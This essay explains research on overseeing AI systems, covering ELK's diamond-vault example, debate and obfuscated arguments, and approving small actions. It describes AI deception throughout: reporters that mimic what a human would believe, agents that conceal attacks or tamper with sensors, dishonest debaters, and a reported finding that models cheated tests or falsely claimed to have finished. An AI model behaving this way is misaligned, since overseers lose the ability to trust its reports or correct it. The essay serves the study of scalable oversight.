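One of his examples is an agent that is supposed to paint original pictures. A copy of an obscure painting may look as good as an original, so a rater who doesn't recognize it will reward copying. The rater can check a log to see whether the agent looked the painting up, but there is no log to check if the agent memorized it during training. A wrong rating matters more when an agent defends a computer network and earns a high rating whenever no attack is visible. An overseer could read all the data crossing the network without recognizing an attack, and would then give the same rating to an agent that stopped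 it and one that only concealed it.

One remedy is for the reviewer to reject any action she doesn't understand, as users of Christiano's approval-directed agents would, according to an essay on Arbital. But this would rule out good actions that work for reasons that are hard to see, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. It is also unclear which actions the rule would exclude, since every action has some consequences that she foresees and others that she doesn't.

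Although people also make decisions with consequences they didn't foresee, Christiano defended demanding more of an overseer. He argued that someone who works out a sophisticated action herself normally knows why it should work, and would hit on a hidden harm only by bad luck, whereas training searches for actions that the overseer rates highly, including those rated too highly. He conceded that people often trust an action simply because similar ones have worked before, and that an overseer who reasons this way faces the same risk.

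### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made the problem more concrete. The report describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond with so many sensors and mechanical devices that only an AI can operate them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterward. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. This gives them a preview of the result, which ordinary approval prompts don't provide.

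Some sequences, however, replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. The predicted video still shows a diamond, so people approve them. More cameras would help, but perhaps not against a very capable system. The researchers also did not want safety to depend on continually adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI.

To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the fake. The researchers therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They call the problem of training it to answer honestly "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

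A natural way to train the reporter is to ask it about simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and reward it for agreeing with them. Two very different reporters would get full reward. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
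|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | There | There |
| A thief visibly takes it | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A perfect fake replaces it | It is there | Gone | There |

People can reliably label only cases like the first two. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in those cases, so ten thousand more of them would not distinguish between the two. If people also label cases like the third, they will label the fake as the diamond, and training will penalize the direct translator for being right. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a hypothetical person asks a human simulator for a superintelligent insight and is told that all problems are the fault of people he already dislikes.

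Christiano and colleagues then considered three ways to get better labels. In the first, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and labels the result herself. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and she uses the ninth, the observers may think of only three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that gives the observers' answers now scores worse. But a reporter that considers all hundred weaknesses scores as well as the direct translator, even though it reasons only with human concepts. That reporter would fail if the AI later relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

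In the second, AI assistants teach people enough to label harder cases. The researchers object that training a model may produce knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that ends in human understanding. For example, training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources than training one only to predict its shape. In the third, an automatic search finds the model of the world that makes the best predictions, and people use that model to label the videos. But the model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people couldn't use it to answer the question.

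These are worst-case arguments. ARC rejects a method if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, and does not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce. The arguments do show that a reporter's agreement with people on easy cases is not, by itself, evidence that it is honest about cases they can't judge.

### Where the research stands

In 2021 the researchers hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. They also ran a contest. One proposal, described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same picture but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter can give different answers and still get both wrong. Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and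 ELK* describes another approach, which aims to distinguish cases in which the predictor expects the diamond to stay from cases in which it expects someone to tamper with the cameras.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Developers can check some of its answers against measurements, but nobody has measured the sunshine, so they can't directly reward a correct answer about it. An agent that gives its best guess about the sunshine may therefore earn the same rewards as one that says what the evaluators would conclude.

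The theorem doesn't show that training will usually produce a dishonest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports that earlier research found patterns in models' internal activity that carry information about whether statements are true, which suggests that a model often has relevant knowledge before it reliably expresses it. The paper's own method varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good the oversight is, in the hope that the model will later answer as though an ideal evaluator were checking. However, no such evaluator exists to supply examples, so the model might learn to answer for a very careful human instead.

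Researchers can practice eliciting hidden knowledge on secrets they have planted themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second model then tried to work out the secret. The models are public, so others can compare their methods on the same problem. This problem is probably easier than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), though, because people already understand the secret and can recognize it when they find it.

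### Is checking easier than producing?

Reviewers could manage without a solution to ELK if they could usually recognize good work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has long argued that they can. He and his colleagues based the research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) on the assumption that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They proposed that other AI systems help where evaluation is still too hard. For example, someone judging a computer chip's design could have these systems estimate how hot it will run and look for security flaws.

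In 2022 Leike supported the assumption with everyday examples. A shopper can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either, because she can try the finished phones. Few shoppers could say whether one component on the circuit board was a good choice, and approving an agent's next action is often more like judging the component. Small steps can therefore make checking harder, because the reviewer has no finished result to test. Leike's argument fits step approval best when a step produces something a person can test by itself, such as a corrected spreadsheet formula.

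Yudkowsky replies that checking fails when a plan relies on aspects of the world that the reviewer doesn't understand. He imagines sending the design of an air conditioner back about a thousand years. People of that time could follow every drawing and still not predict that the machine would blow cold air, because they didn't know that a gas can cool as it expands. Dividing the work into small steps wouldn't help. An inspector could watch the builders bend a pipe, seal a joint and fill the coil, and could understand and approve each action without knowing what the machine would do.

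The inspector could find out by switching it on, which supports Leike, but this test works only because cold air is easy to feel and harmless. If the coil slowly leaked a poisonous gas, the same test would look like a success.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that people misjudge even products they own. His example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the building and so draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and rate it highly, but few notice the warm air coming in. They may still have chosen well, since the machine does cool the room and they may have wanted a cheaper model. But a reviewer can likewise see the intended effect of a small step and miss another effect elsewhere.

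The dispute is therefore largely about which kinds of task matter most. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute use a scale that Leike proposed in 2024, which runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Experts can agree on whether an answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is correct. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to check, such as whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can see without being able to define a bus. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds.

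Their main concern is AI systems that do research on the safety of later AI systems, because people might discover an error there only after someone had released a dangerous system. They expect such errors to be harder to find than human ones, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Some of the remaining mistakes will be ones that people don't make and so don't look for, and some arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

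Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, but that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. For most of what agents do now, reviewers' inattention and lack of information are probably larger problems than any limit on what they could understand.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

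A reviewer who can't judge an action herself could ask the AI to justify it in steps small enough for her to check, and ask a second AI to attack the weakest one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this kind of debate, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often give a long argument in which almost every step was sound and neither debater could find the flaw. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

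Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that is known not to be prime but is too hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. A judge might see through this argument because factoring is famously hard. They found the same difficulty in arguments about physics, such as one about an iceberg, where the judge had no such clue.

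An honest argument can look as suspicious as a dishonest one, because an honest expert may also need a long argument and an opponent can always reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, so she will usually see 20 sound steps whether the argument is honest or not. She also can't just trust steps that seem nearly certain, because small doubts add up over a long argument.

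A cumulative violation is easier to deal with than an obfuscated argument, because a complete record can show which earlier step explains it. In an obfuscated argument, even a debater who knows that the conclusion is wrong can't find the faulty step. Her knowledge may come from long experience that she can't turn into an argument a layperson could check. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in the form an AI uses but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

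Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that they can search it for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't change the conclusion. They expected many important decisions to lack such an argument.

### What later work on debate can guarantee

Researchers have since tried to define which arguments debate can handle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which one AI divides a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion too much.

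*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this result with a guarantee that holds for each question, rather than on average over many. In its method, the first debater must divide her claim into smaller ones. The second debater can then either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims, in which case she loses, or choose one claim to examine further.

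Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks ten of the 66 at random, he has about a 96% chance of including a false one. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to overturn her conclusion, and ten random picks have only a 20% chance of including it. In that case, Bob can object that her argument is too fragile.

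Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number, *ρ*, which is 4 when two-thirds of the papers supposedly agree. If the debaters divide claims into smaller ones *d* times, then

chance of exposing a false claim in one debate ≥ 1/*ρ*^*d*

With *ρ* at 4 and three rounds of division, a debate has at least a one in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 repeated debates would expose it 95% of the time. Each round divides a claim into 99, so checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. The researchers also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking individual questions.

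The result gives little assurance about long runs of actions. The claim that none of 720 actions does serious harm is as fragile as possible, since a single exception makes it false. *ρ* is therefore 720, and one random pick may have only a one-in-720 chance of finding the exception. Debate would still help if the second AI could recognize the harmful action, but the guarantee would then come from that AI's knowledge of the subject rather than from the rules of the debate.

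Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the usual forms of debate suit fuzzy questions, because these methods assume that a person can judge each small claim correctly and that the answers are easy to combine. Suppose ten experiments each double the odds that a system is safe. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten depend on one mistaken assumption, they may show nothing. Similarly, a manager who approves ten deletions because the agent has labeled the files as duplicates relies on one judgment for all ten.

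### When a small step limits the harm

Making each action small limits the harm it can do only if its effects are local (confined to something the reviewer can inspect), visible (shown there in a form she can understand) and reversible. Moving a file to another subfolder meets all three conditions if nothing else depends on the file's location. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the agent knows, because she can look at the result and move the file back.

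Other actions are just as small but fail at least one condition. An email leaves the folder and can't be recalled. Adding one example to the data used to train another AI changes one line in a file that anyone can read and delete, but nobody can tell from that line how the trained system will behave. Changing one setting on a company's network may be easy to reverse, but that doesn't help if the damage builds up for months before anyone connects it with the change. In the vault, ten small movements of the machinery could replace the diamond just as a single large movement could.

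Staging an action or trying it in an isolated copy helps only if the copy includes whatever the action affects, and no copy can show how a client will respond to an email. When no copy can include an action's important effects, the reviewer must either trust the AI's prediction or refuse the action. Christiano and colleagues worried that AI systems whose plans people can't follow may turn out to be very effective, which would give companies a strong incentive to use them. A company that refused such plans would then get worse results than competitors that accepted them.
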